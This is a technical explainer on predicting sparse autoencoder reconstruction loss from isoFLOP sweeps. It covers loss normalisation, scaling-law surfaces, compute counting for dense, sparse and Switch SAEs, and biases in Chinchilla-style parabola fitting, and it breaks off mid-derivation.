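# Predicting the reconstruction loss of sparse autoencoders from small-budget isoFLOP curves

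## Sparse autoencoders, their loss, and scaling laws

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a two-layer neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another network, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. Training lowers a loss, a number that mostly measures how poorly the SAE rebuilds its input. The loss falls in a regular way as SAEs grow and train on more data, so researchers can train many small SAEs using little compute and extrapolate to a size they have not yet trained. They often do this with isoFLOP curves. Each curve shows the loss of SAEs trained with the same number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), divided differently between SAE size and amount of data. The lowest point on a curve is the best loss achievable with that compute budget, and a line through the lowest points of several curves gives a forecast for a larger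 budget.

Predicting the loss is useful because large SAEs now take a lot of compute to train. The training runs in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) each used 5 to 50 million activation vectors and finished in under an hour on one graphics processor. A year later, *Gemma Scope* (2024), a release of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of disk for stored activations. A team planning one run at the top of its compute budget has to choose the size of the SAE and the amount of data before the run starts, and it rarely has enough compute for a second try. It can base that choice on a sweep of small runs. The team can also use the predicted loss to judge whether ten times the compute would bring a worthwhile improvement. If a finished run's loss is well above the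 prediction, something is probably wrong with the run.

### Activations and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents every token as a vector of d numbers, called activations. Most of the SAEs discussed below are trained on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. The model that supplies the activations is called the subject model.

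A single coordinate of an activation vector is often hard to interpret because it may respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) offers an explanation. It supposes that a network represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in activation space, and that an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d, so a network could represent far more features than it has dimensions. These features would interfere with each other, since one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. The interference is small when features are sparse, because few are active at once.

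Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a small network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They wrote that it was very unclear how far this carries over to real language models. If it does, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a list much longer than d, and an SAE is meant to recover that list.

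### Encoder, decoder and training objective

In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a basic SAE computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is an activation vector of length d. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix with n rows, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero. This gives z, a vector with one entry for each of the n latents. The dictionary size n is usually many times larger than d. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction for one latent. The decoder weights these directions by the entries of z, sums them, and adds an offset to get the reconstruction x̂. If 32 of 32,768 latents are active on a token, the reconstruction is the sum of 32 weighted directions and the offset.

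Nothing in these equations makes z sparse. One way to get sparsity is to add a penalty to the squared error:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The L1 norm ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the latents, and the coefficient λ sets its weight in the loss. Researchers care about L0, the number of active latents, but L0 has no useful gradient, so they penalize the L1 norm instead. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues explain two defects of this substitute in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. First, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents, by shrinking z and lengthening the decoder columns to match. To prevent this, researchers either hold the columns at length one or include their length in the penalty. Second, the penalty causes shrinkage by pulling active latents towards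 zero along with the inactive ones, so the SAE systematically underestimates how strongly a feature is present.

Gao and colleagues avoided the penalty with an activation function named TopK:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, and its training loss is only the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². The researcher therefore chooses the sparsity directly instead of influencing it through the sparsity penalty's coefficient λ. Later work also uses BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active latents, and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold that a latent must pass to count as active.

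### Normalised error, and which losses are comparable

Whether a squared error of 3 is good depends on how large the activations are. Gao and colleagues therefore divide the squared error by the error from always predicting the mean activation. This ratio is called the normalised mean squared error (normalised MSE).

Suppose an SAE reconstructs the activation vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) as (3, 3) and (4, 0). Each reconstruction has a squared error of 1. The mean of the two original vectors is (4, 2), and each lies at a squared distance of 5 from it, so the normalised MSE is 1/5, or 0.20. Perfect reconstruction gives 0, and always predicting the mean gives 1. Values above 1 are also possible, as noted in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), which calls the same ratio the fraction of variance unexplained. Many papers report explained variance,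 which is one minus the normalised MSE, or 0.80 here.

The same name can refer to different formulas. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) divides each squared error by the squared length of the activation vector itself. Both vectors in the example have a squared length of 25, so the same two reconstructions would score 0.04 instead of 0.20.

Even losses computed with the same formula are hard to compare when sparsity differs. Under the L1 objective, λ is part of the loss, so two runs with different λ minimise different quantities, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) warns that their losses are not comparable. Reconstruction error without the penalty still depends on λ. Anthropic trained three SAEs on the residual stream of a four-layer model, each with 131,072 latents and 200,000 training steps. With λ at 2, about 82 latents were active per token and the normalised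 MSE was 0.095. With λ at 5, the figures were 33 and 0.163. With λ at 10, they were 9 and 0.255, an error 2.7 times that at λ = 2.

The same goes for k, since a larger k lets the decoder sum more terms. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs of one size on the open model Llama-3.1 8B. A TopK version with 32 active latents explained 68.1% of the variance, and a JumpReLU version with about 100 explained 76.3%. This does not show that JumpReLU is the better design, because the JumpReLU version used more active latents.

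A scaling curve therefore has to hold λ or k fixed. Fixing k is cleaner because, under an L1 objective, sparsity can change along a single isoFLOP curve. Anthropic saw cases in which training half as many latents for twice as long used the same compute and changed the squared error and the L1 norm by less than 1%, but cut the number of active latents by 30%. Gao and colleagues raise another difficulty, which remains even when k is fixed. Choosing k latents from a longer list conveys more information, so a larger dictionary reaches a given error more easily.

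### Power laws and loss floors

A power law is a relation L = A/x^α, where L is the loss and x might be dictionary size, data or compute. Taking logarithms gives log L = log A − α log x, which is a straight line with slope −α, so scaling plots use logarithmic axes and extrapolation can look as simple as extending a line. The exponent α determines how much each doubling of x reduces the loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found an exponent of about 0.076 for the number of parameters in a language model, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling would multiply it by 0.71. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, take it as established that SAE loss also falls as a power law in the number of latents.

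A pure power law approaches zero, but real losses may not. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of image, video and mathematics models. The constant is the irreducible loss, or loss floor, and the rest is the reducible loss. Only the reducible loss forms a straight line on logarithmic axes, because the total loss flattens as it nears the floor.

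Ignoring the bend can make predictions far too low. Suppose a loss has a floor of 0.20 and a reducible part that starts at 0.40 and falls with exponent 0.5, so that it drops tenfold whenever x grows a hundredfold. The total is 0.60 at the start, 0.24 after the first hundredfold increase and 0.204 after the next. A straight line through the first two points on log-log axes would predict 0.096 for the third, which is less than half the true value and below the floor. Gao and colleagues write that they were initially unsure whether SAE loss should have a floor, but including one improved their fits substantially.

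### The loss surface and isoFLOP contours

Kaplan and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data. They found that with ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times larger but trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's team used the same schedule length for every run, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule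 matched to their length, and this error carried over into the extrapolation.

One of their methods fits a single surface to all the runs. Written for an SAE with n latents and T training tokens, it is

L(n,T) = E + A/n^α + B/T^β

E is the loss that remains as both n and T grow without limit. A/n^α is the error due to the finite size of the dictionary, and B/T^β is the error due to stopping training after a finite number of steps. We call α the width exponent and β the data exponent. As T grows, the data term vanishes and the loss approaches E + A/n^α, the converged loss of an SAE of size n. Because the terms add, training on more data cannot remove the error caused by a small dictionary.

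Koriagin and colleagues fitted this surface to BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 32 active latents. Converted from explained variance to normalised MSE, their constants are E = 0.240, A = 0.328, α = 0.486, B = 0.440 and β = 0.477. These reproduce the measurements if n is in thousands of latents and T is in millions of tokens. Training compute grows with the product of n and T when other settings stay the same, so the rows below lie on one isoFLOP contour. They are calculated from the fit for activations that the SAE sees only once.

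| Latents | Training tokens | Width term | Data term | Predicted normalised MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 1,280 million | 0.085 | 0.014 | 0.340 |
| 32,000 | 640 million | 0.061 | 0.020 | 0.321 |
| 64,000 | 320 million | 0.043 | 0.028 | 0.312 |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.310 |
| 256,000 | 80 million | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.317 |
| 512,000 | 40 million | 0.016 | 0.076 | 0.332 |

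The loss is lowest at roughly 100,000 latents. Much smaller dictionaries lack the capacity to use all their training data, which wastes compute, while much larger ones run out of compute before they have trained enough. Koriagin and colleagues measured losses of 0.347 and 0.320 for the combinations in the top two rows. The bottom two rows are outside the range they trained and are included only to show the loss rising on the other side of the minimum.

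Hoffmann and colleagues also found such minima without using the surface. They chose nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs and trained models of many sizes at each, setting the number of tokens so that every run used its full budget. For each budget, they plotted final loss against model size, which they called an IsoFLOP profile, and fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss. They then fitted a power law to the best sizes. The method is still used for language models, and the minima can forecast the loss as well as the size. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this at ten times the largest budget in the fit, where the predicted loss was 2.74 and the measured loss was 2.76.

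In April 2024, Anthropic applied compute-optimal scaling to SAEs by sweeping over dictionary size and training steps on a four-layer transformer. The following month, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) used a similar analysis to choose how long to train an SAE with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Later that year, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI fitted scaling laws to TopK SAEs on GPT-4.

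## Counting the compute of a training run

Drawing an isoFLOP contour requires a formula for the compute used in a training run. Papers on SAEs use several formulas, which include different operations. The choice of formula changes both the best dictionary size at a given budget and the loss at that size.

### Six matrix products

Nearly all the arithmetic in SAE training is matrix multiplication. Multiplying a matrix with n rows and d columns by a vector of length d takes n × d multiplications and about as many additions, or about 2 × n × d FLOPs. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels et al., 2024) divides a training step into six main computations, each a product of this size if no shortcuts are used. Two are in the forward pass, which produces the reconstruction, and four are in the backward pass, which computes how a small change in each weight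 would change the loss.

| Computation | What it multiplies | Dense cost per token | Cost with sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward pass | encoder weights and input | 2nd | 2nd |
| Decoder forward pass | decoder weights and latents | 2nd | 2kd |
| Decoder gradient | reconstruction error and latents | 2nd | 2kd |
| Latent gradient | decoder weights and reconstruction error | 2nd | 2kd |
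| Encoder gradient | latent gradient and input | 2nd | 2kd |
| Pre-bias gradient | encoder weights and latent gradient | 2nd | 2nd per batch |

The dense costs add up to 12nd FLOPs per token. A common rule for neural networks gives the same number: training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, and an SAE has about 2nd parameters. The activation function and the offsets add only a few operations per latent or per dimension, and the optimiser updates the weights once per batch of thousands of tokens, so the formula leaves both out. Over T training tokens the total is

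C = 12ndT

For a given subject model, d is fixed, so compute is proportional to n times T. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses the same proportionality, with training steps instead of tokens.

An SAE with 131,072 latents on the residual stream of Llama-3.1 8B, where d is 4,096, has 1.07 billion parameters. Each training token takes 12 × 131,072 × 4,096, or 6.4 × 10^9, FLOPs. Training on 1.28 billion tokens, the largest budget in Koriagin and colleagues' experiments, takes 8.2 × 10^18 FLOPs.

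### Sparse kernels

In a TopK autoencoder, most of the operations in a dense matrix product multiply by latents that are zero. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines, known as kernels, that skip these operations. The decoder's forward pass reads only the k columns that belong to active latents, and only those columns and the k matching rows of the encoder receive a gradient. To get the gradient of the pre-bias, the offset subtracted from the input, they sum the latent gradients over the batch and then multiply by the encoder weights once, instead of once per token.

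The encoder's forward pass has no such shortcut, because finding the k largest latents requires computing all n. The compute per token falls from 12nd to about 2nd + 8kd FLOPs. With 131,072 latents and k = 32, the second term is a thousandth of the first, and the run above drops from 8.2 × 10^18 to 1.4 × 10^18 FLOPs. Gao and colleagues accordingly report a reduction of up to sixfold. The reduction is smaller when k is a sizeable fraction of n. They also trained SAEs with 2,048 latents, 512 of them active, for which the same formula gives only a threefold reduction.

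The auxiliary loss, which keeps latents from dying, adds only about 10% to the training compute because it reuses the encoder's forward pass.

### Producing the activations

Every activation vector comes from running the subject model, and 12ndT leaves out that compute. A forward pass takes roughly two FLOPs for each parameter a token passes through, plus some for attention. *MoE-CAP* (2025), a benchmark of mixture-of-experts systems, uses the same count. Koriagin and colleagues took activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B. A token reaches that point after passing through half of the model's 32 layers, or about 3.5 billion parameters, which requires about 7 × 10^9 FLOPs. Training the example SAE on the resulting activation vector takes slightly less, 6.4 × 10^9 FLOPs. With sparse kernels, producing the activation takes 6.5 times as much compute as training on it.

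A standard transformer layer has about 12d² parameters, so running any such model up to layer ℓ takes about 24ℓd² FLOPs per token. This equals the 12nd FLOPs per token used to train the autoencoder when n is about 2ℓd. At the sixteenth layer, that is a dictionary about 32 times as wide as the activations.

Training several SAEs on the same activations reduces the compute per SAE. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) counts the compute for producing activations separately from the compute for training each SAE. Its totals for Pythia 1B, a small open model, imply about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOPs to produce activations for a billion tokens and 0.67 × 10^18 to train one SAE. With a single SAE, the activations would therefore account for most of the total. But one pass through the model produces activations for all 16 layers, so with an SAE on each layer they account for only 14%.

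The runs of a sweep can share activations, but a single large run at the end needs all the compute for generating its own. Storing the activations and training on them more than once spreads that compute over more training, but takes disk space. Koriagin and colleagues put the storage for 1.28 billion Llama activations at 9.54 tebibytes.

Including this cost changes the shape of the contour. Let g be the cost of producing one activation vector. Then

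C = T(12nd + g) = 12dT(n + n_g), where n_g = g/(12d)

Here n_g is the dictionary size at which the two amounts of compute are equal, about 142,000 latents in the Llama example. Far below that size, doubling the dictionary adds little compute per token, so a run with a fixed compute budget trains on only slightly fewer tokens. Under C = 12ndT, by contrast, doubling the dictionary always halves the number of tokens.

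The size of the effect can be calculated from the loss surface L(n,T) = E + A/n^α + B/T^β. This calculation is not a published result. Minimising the loss with C held fixed gives

α · A/n^α = s · β · B/T^β, where s = n/(n + n_g)

The factor s is the share of compute spent on the SAE itself. If activations add no compute, s is 1. Otherwise s is below 1, and balancing the two sides requires a smaller width term relative to the data term, which means a larger dictionary and fewer tokens. The table applies this to a budget of 10^18 FLOPs, using the constants that Koriagin and colleagues fitted and replacing 12nd with 2nd for sparse kernels.

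| Cost counted per token | Best dictionary size | Training tokens | Predicted normalised MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12nd | 103,000 | 199 million | 0.310 |
| 12nd + g | 148,000 | 71 million | 0.327 |
| 2nd | 249,000 | 493 million | 0.285 |
| 2nd + g | 446,000 | 95 million | 0.307 |

Including the activations in the compute count makes the best dictionary 44% larger with dense products and 79% larger with sparse kernels. Only the first row lies within the range of sizes and budgets that Koriagin and colleagues used in training, so the other rows are better evidence for the direction of the shift than for its exact size.

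### Switch SAEs

With sparse kernels, the encoder's forward pass is the main use of compute in training. Mudide and colleagues reduce this compute with the Switch SAE, a design borrowed from mixture-of-experts language models. They split the dictionary among N small TopK autoencoders, called experts, and run only one expert on each token.

A small linear layer called the router first computes a score for each expert from the activation vector x. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the SAE selects the expert i with the highest probability p_i. That expert computes its n/N latents from x − b_pre, keeps the k largest and decodes them. Writing E_i for the expert's output, the reconstruction is

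x̂ = p_i E_i(x − b_pre) + b_pre

Selecting one expert is all-or-nothing, so it gives the router no gradient. Multiplying the output by p_i provides one. Training also adds a penalty proportional to N Σ f_i P_i, where f_i is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i and P_i is the average probability the router assigns to it. The penalty is lowest when all experts receive equal shares of the tokens.

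Mudide and colleagues count 6(2nd/N + Nd) FLOPs per token for a sparse autoencoder with n latents, N experts and input dimension d. The second term is for the router. They treat it as negligible and describe the saving as roughly N-fold, up to 128-fold in their experiments. But with 24,576 latents and 128 experts, the router makes up a quarter of the parameters used on each token, and their formula gives a 96-fold saving.

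"Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders" tests Switch SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, where d is 768, training each SAE on about 820 million tokens. The first experiment fixes k, the number of active latents, at 32 and plots reconstruction error against training FLOPs for TopK SAEs and for Switch SAEs with 8 and 64 experts. The Switch SAEs had lower error at equal compute, and often matched a TopK SAE's error with about a tenth of the compute. The second experiment compares a TopK SAE of 24,576 latents with Switch SAEs that have two, four or eight experts of that size, so all of them used about the same compute per token. The Switch SAEs had lower error at every sparsity from 8 to 128 active latents, and adding experts lowered it further.

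TopK SAEs have lower reconstruction error than Switch SAEs with the same number of parameters. The normalised errors below, converted from explained variance, are for SAEs with 64 active latents. Both SAEs in each pair have the same total number of latents, but the Switch SAE does about an eighth of the computation.

| Activations | TopK | Switch, 8 experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, residual stream | 0.011 | 0.013 |
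| GPT-2 small, layer 8, attention output | 0.154 | 0.197 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, MLP output | 0.218 | 0.267 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, residual stream | 0.039 | 0.045 |

The Switch SAE's error is 15 to 28% higher in these rows. Mudide and colleagues attribute the gap to duplication, because experts whose tokens share a feature must each learn their own copy of it. In Switch SAEs, 5 to 10% of decoder directions had a near-copy elsewhere in the dictionary (a cosine similarity above 0.9), compared with almost none in the TopK SAE. The gap at equal parameter count narrowed as the SAEs grew. Mudide and colleagues expect it to matter little in large runs, but this is an extrapolation from scaling curves measured only on GPT-2 small.

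### Other ways to change the cost of a latent

In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) also used layer 8 of GPT-2 small and matched FLOPs, but they found no advantage for Switch SAEs. Their Switch SAE, with 24,576 latents in 32 experts, did not beat a TopK SAE with 768 latents. Their design, Scale SAE, runs two or more experts on each token and picks the k largest latents across those experts. It also learns to amplify the differences between the encoder directions within an expert. Its error was 37% lower than that of the next-best design at 32 active latents and 43% lower at 128.

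The two studies use different amounts of compute per token. In Mudide and colleagues' equal-compute experiment, each expert had 24,576 latents, 32 times the activation dimension, while each Switch expert in Xu and colleagues' experiment had 768, no more than the activation dimension. Xu and colleagues also report that training was unstable whenever they ran a single expert per token, which may have weakened their Switch baseline. They matched all designs at roughly one level of compute, so their results do not show whether Scale SAE keeps its lead as budgets grow.

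Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, keep a single dictionary and make its encoder smaller. Their KronSAE computes two short lists of intermediate values and forms a latent from each pairing of a value in one list with a value in the other. The latent is the square root of their product if both values are positive, and zero otherwise. Two lists of four give 16 latents from 8 projections of the input, which halves the encoder's main computation. On Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, cutting encoder FLOPs by more than 40% lowered explained variance by less than 1%. They trained all designs on the same number of tokens, so they did not test whether using the saved compute for more data or more latents would bring the error below that of a TopK SAE.

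Ghilardi and colleagues save compute by training one SAE per group of neighbouring layers instead of one per layer. On Pythia 1B, this cut total compute, including the compute for activations, by 54%. They also used the same reduced compute to train a smaller SAE for every layer. These smaller SAEs had a normalised error of 0.188, against 0.182 for the grouped SAEs.

Some designs use more compute per latent. Gated SAEs, which decide whether a latent is active separately from how strongly, need an extra decoder pass in training. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts the decoder's compute at about 1.5 times the usual. Other designs search for a good set of latents in repeated steps, each of which uses about as much compute as an ordinary encoder pass. The implementation in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) takes 12 to 14 times as long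 to train as BatchTopK.

The argument for using more compute in the encoder comes from O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. They prove that an encoder made of one matrix and a simple nonlinearity cannot always find the right latents, even when the activation vector contains enough information to identify them. A better encoder could therefore infer the latents more accurately with the same dictionary. Most of their comparisons of accuracy against FLOPs use small synthetic problems, typically with 16 features in 8 dimensions, so they provide little evidence on whether the extra compute is worthwhile for a dictionary of 100,000 latents.

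### Moving a scaling law from one count to another

Two papers can give very different FLOP figures for the same run. Kurochkin and colleagues count only the forward pass, treat a multiplication and an addition as one operation, and assume a sparse decoder, which gives d(n + k) per token. For the Llama example this is 5.4 × 10^8, a twelfth of the 6.4 × 10^9 found above. The totals of Ghilardi and colleagues come to 10nd per token, which is 12nd minus the cost of the pre-bias gradient.

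When two counts differ by a constant factor, converting between them is easy. The best combination of n and T for a given run stays the same, and the curve of loss against compute shifts along the compute axis without changing its slope. Forgetting to convert can still cause large errors. In the fit by Koriagin and colleagues, the lowest reducible loss falls roughly as C^−0.24. If a team fits its law with 12nd but plans a run with sparse kernels by reading the law at the number of FLOPs the run will use, the team will overestimate the reducible loss by 54%, because the same FLOPs now cover six times as much training.

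Activations account for most of the total compute when dictionaries are small and a shrinking share as n grows, so no constant factor can correct for them. If the same fitted surface held at every scale, the reducible loss in the Llama example would fall with an exponent of 0.34 between 10^17 and 10^18 total FLOPs, but only 0.27 between 10^19 and 10^20. A power law fitted to total compute at small budgets would then be too steep and predict too low a loss for the large run. A team can avoid this by fitting the loss to n and T directly and adding up the compute afterwards.

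The compute needed to produce activations also reduces the benefit of a more efficient architecture. In the Llama example, a Switch SAE with eight experts cuts the dense training compute from 6.4 × 10^9 to 0.8 × 10^9 FLOPs per token. Producing the activation takes another 7 × 10^9, so the total falls only from 13.4 × 10^9 to 7.8 × 10^9, a factor of 1.7 instead of 8. A team also has to run a separate sweep for the Switch SAE. It can't get the loss curve by rescaling the compute axis of a TopK law, because duplicated features change how much each latent reduces the error.

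## Training along fixed-compute contours and finding the best dictionary size

The isoFLOP procedure that Hoffmann and colleagues used for language models works the same way for SAEs, with dictionary size in place of model size. They called it Approach 2, the second of three methods they compared.

### The procedure

A team starts by choosing several compute budgets, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. A wide range helps because the team will later extend a line far beyond the largest budget, and any error in the slope causes a larger prediction error the further the line extends. Most of the compute goes to the contour with the largest budget. With three budgets spaced tenfold apart and five runs at each, the sweep uses 5.55 times the largest budget, and the five runs on the top contour account for 5 of that 5.55.

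At each budget C, the team picks several dictionary sizes, often each double the last. The compute formula then determines the number of training tokens for each size. If C = 12ndT, that number is T = C/(12dn).

Each run also needs a learning-rate schedule that matches its length, a requirement Kaplan's team missed and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected. Results for shorter budgets therefore can't be taken from the checkpoints of one long run per size, although that would take much less compute. A constant learning rate avoids the problem because a checkpoint halfway through the run is identical to a finished run of half the length. Gao and colleagues trained most of their SAEs without warm-up or decay. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) used a compromise called warmup–stable–decay, which holds the learning rate steady for most of training and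 lowers it at the end. With this schedule, the study needed only one training trajectory per model size.

Plotted against log n, the final losses at one budget form a U. The team fits a parabola to them by least squares,

L = p(log n)² + q log n + r

and takes its lowest point, log n* = −q/(2p), as the best dictionary size for that budget. The smallest and largest dictionaries both need to have a higher loss than those in between. If the loss is still falling at the largest size, the parabola may put the minimum at a size nobody has trained, and the team should add a larger run before trusting it.

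The last step is to fit a straight line through the minima from all the budgets,

log n* = a log C + constant

The slope a determines how fast the best dictionary size grows with compute. To size a large run, the team reads n* off the line at the new budget and calculates the number of tokens as T = C/(12dn*).

### A worked contour

We can use the loss surface that Koriagin and colleagues fitted, with the constants given earlier, in place of real training runs. The table gives the predicted loss for five dictionary sizes on the contour of about 2 × 10^18 FLOPs, the budget that trains 64,000 latents on 640 million tokens. Column x is the number of doublings from 128,000 latents.

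| Latents | x | Training tokens | Width term | Data term | Predicted normalised MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | −2 | 1,280 million | 0.0609 | 0.0145 | 0.3154 |
| 64,000 | −1 | 640 million | 0.0435 | 0.0202 | 0.3036 |
| 128,000 | 0 | 320 million | 0.0310 | 0.0281 | 0.2991 |
| 256,000 | 1 | 160 million | 0.0222 | 0.0391 | 0.3012 |
| 512,000 | 2 | 80 million | 0.0158 | 0.0544 | 0.3102 |

The least-squares parabola through these five losses is

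L = 0.2991 − 0.00127x + 0.00343x²

The parabola's lowest point is at x = 0.00127/(2 × 0.00343), or about 0.18 doublings above 128,000 latents, which is 145,000 latents. Minimising the surface exactly also gives 145,000 latents, trained on 283 million tokens. The loss at that point is 0.2990, only 0.0001 below the loss at 128,000 latents.

Real losses would not fit a curve this closely. For the combinations in the top two rows, Koriagin and colleagues measured best losses of 0.319 and 0.301, so the surface is off by 0.003 to 0.004 at each. These errors are almost as large as the difference in loss between the rows for 64,000 and 128,000 latents. Independent random errors of 0.005 in each of the five losses would typically move the parabola's lowest point by about 18%, and errors of 0.001 would move it by about 3%. Koriagin and colleagues also trained no dictionary larger than 128,000 latents,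 so the right-hand side of this U, including the minimum, is an extrapolation.

### Why the best size follows a power law

The straight line in the last step follows from the shape of the surface. When activations add no compute, the balance derived in the previous section puts the minimum where αA/n^α = βB/T^β. The budget then fixes the product P = nT, so replacing T with P/n and solving for n gives the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues derived for language models:

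n* = G · P^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

Since P is proportional to C, the best dictionary size n* grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best number of tokens, P/n*, grows as C^(α/(α+β)). The larger β is relative to α, the more of any extra compute should go to latents, because fewer additional tokens are needed to reduce the data term.

With α = 0.486 and β = 0.477, the best number of latents grows as compute to the power 0.495, and the best number of training tokens as compute to the power 0.505. With ten times the compute, the best dictionary is 3.13 times as large and trains on 3.20 times as many tokens. At 2 × 10^17, 2 × 10^18 and 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, the best sizes are about 46,000, 145,000 and 453,000 latents. For language models, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for model size at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 with their three approaches.

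The power law is exact only if compute is proportional to nT. If the count also includes the subject model's forward pass, the line bends. With the same constants, the slope is about 0.32 where producing activations takes nearly all the compute, and it rises towards 0.495 as SAE training takes a larger share. A line fitted through the minima of small budgets would then underestimate the best dictionary size for a large run.

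### Anthropic's two sweeps

Anthropic's April 2024 sweep used activations from the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. The team varied only the dictionary size and the number of training steps, keeping settings such as the learning rate and batch size fixed. It tracked a loss equal to the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty, so the settings that minimize this loss may not minimize reconstruction error. The results were qualitatively similar with other weightings, and when the team replaced the L1 norm with the number of active latents.

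Anthropic warned that the details of the trends would probably vary with the subject model, the layer and the optimisation settings, and that tuning the learning rate together with the size and number of steps might change them. It expected many of the qualitative trends to hold more widely, and recommended that other groups run similar sweeps.

A month later, Templeton and colleagues ran a sweep on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, using the same L1 coefficient of 5. They trained for a single pass over the data, so the number of steps was proportional to the number of distinct activations. The loss at the best allocation fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best numbers of latents and steps also followed approximate power laws. The number of latents grew somewhat faster than the number of steps, though they cautioned that this might change at higher budgets.

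If their loss has the same additive form as the surface above, faster growth in latents means that a is greater than 0.5 and β is greater than α. The constants from Llama-3.1 8B give an a of 0.495, which is slightly below 0.5, but the difference is too small to mean much. The two analyses also measure different losses on different models.

Templeton and colleagues used the scaling analysis to set the number of training steps for their SAE with 34 million latents, and they chose its learning rate from a narrow range the analysis suggested. About 65% of the latents were dead by the end of training. The run is one of the clearest cases of small runs determining the design of a very expensive SAE. Other teams can copy the method but not the numbers, because the paper gives no exponents and omits the units from some plots to protect details of a proprietary model.

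### Biases from fitting a parabola

A U-shaped contour is only approximately a parabola. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by applying the procedure to synthetic loss surfaces with known optima. They used noise-free losses for 15 model sizes at each of five budgets between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOPs. They then extrapolated to 10^24 FLOPs and compared the procedure's estimate of the optimal number of training tokens with the true value.

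The procedure recovered the right answer almost perfectly when the two exponents were equal and each set of sizes was centred on the true minimum. It did not when the exponents were unequal, even though the data contained no noise. The figures below are from a companion article, Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*. The middle column uses exponents published for Chinchilla, and the right-hand column uses a surface whose exponents differ by a factor of three.

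| Range of sizes sampled | α = 0.31, β = 0.31 | α = 0.34, β = 0.28 | α = 0.465, β = 0.155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 2 times the optimum | 0% | −0.3% | −1.7% |
| 1/4 to 4 times | 0% | −1.3% | −6.5% |
| 1/8 to 8 times | 0% | −2.9% | −13.9% |
| 1/16 to 16 times | 0% | −5.1% | −23.1% |

Real experiments usually fall in the two middle rows. A negative figure means too few tokens, and therefore too large a model.

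To see where the error comes from, let x be the natural logarithm of n/n*, the distance from the best size. Along one contour the surface becomes

L = E + s(e^(−αx)/α + e^(βx)/β)

where s is the value that αA/n^α and βB/T^β share at the minimum. Expanding around x = 0 gives

L ≈ L* + s[(α + β)x²/2 + (β² − α²)x³/6 + …]

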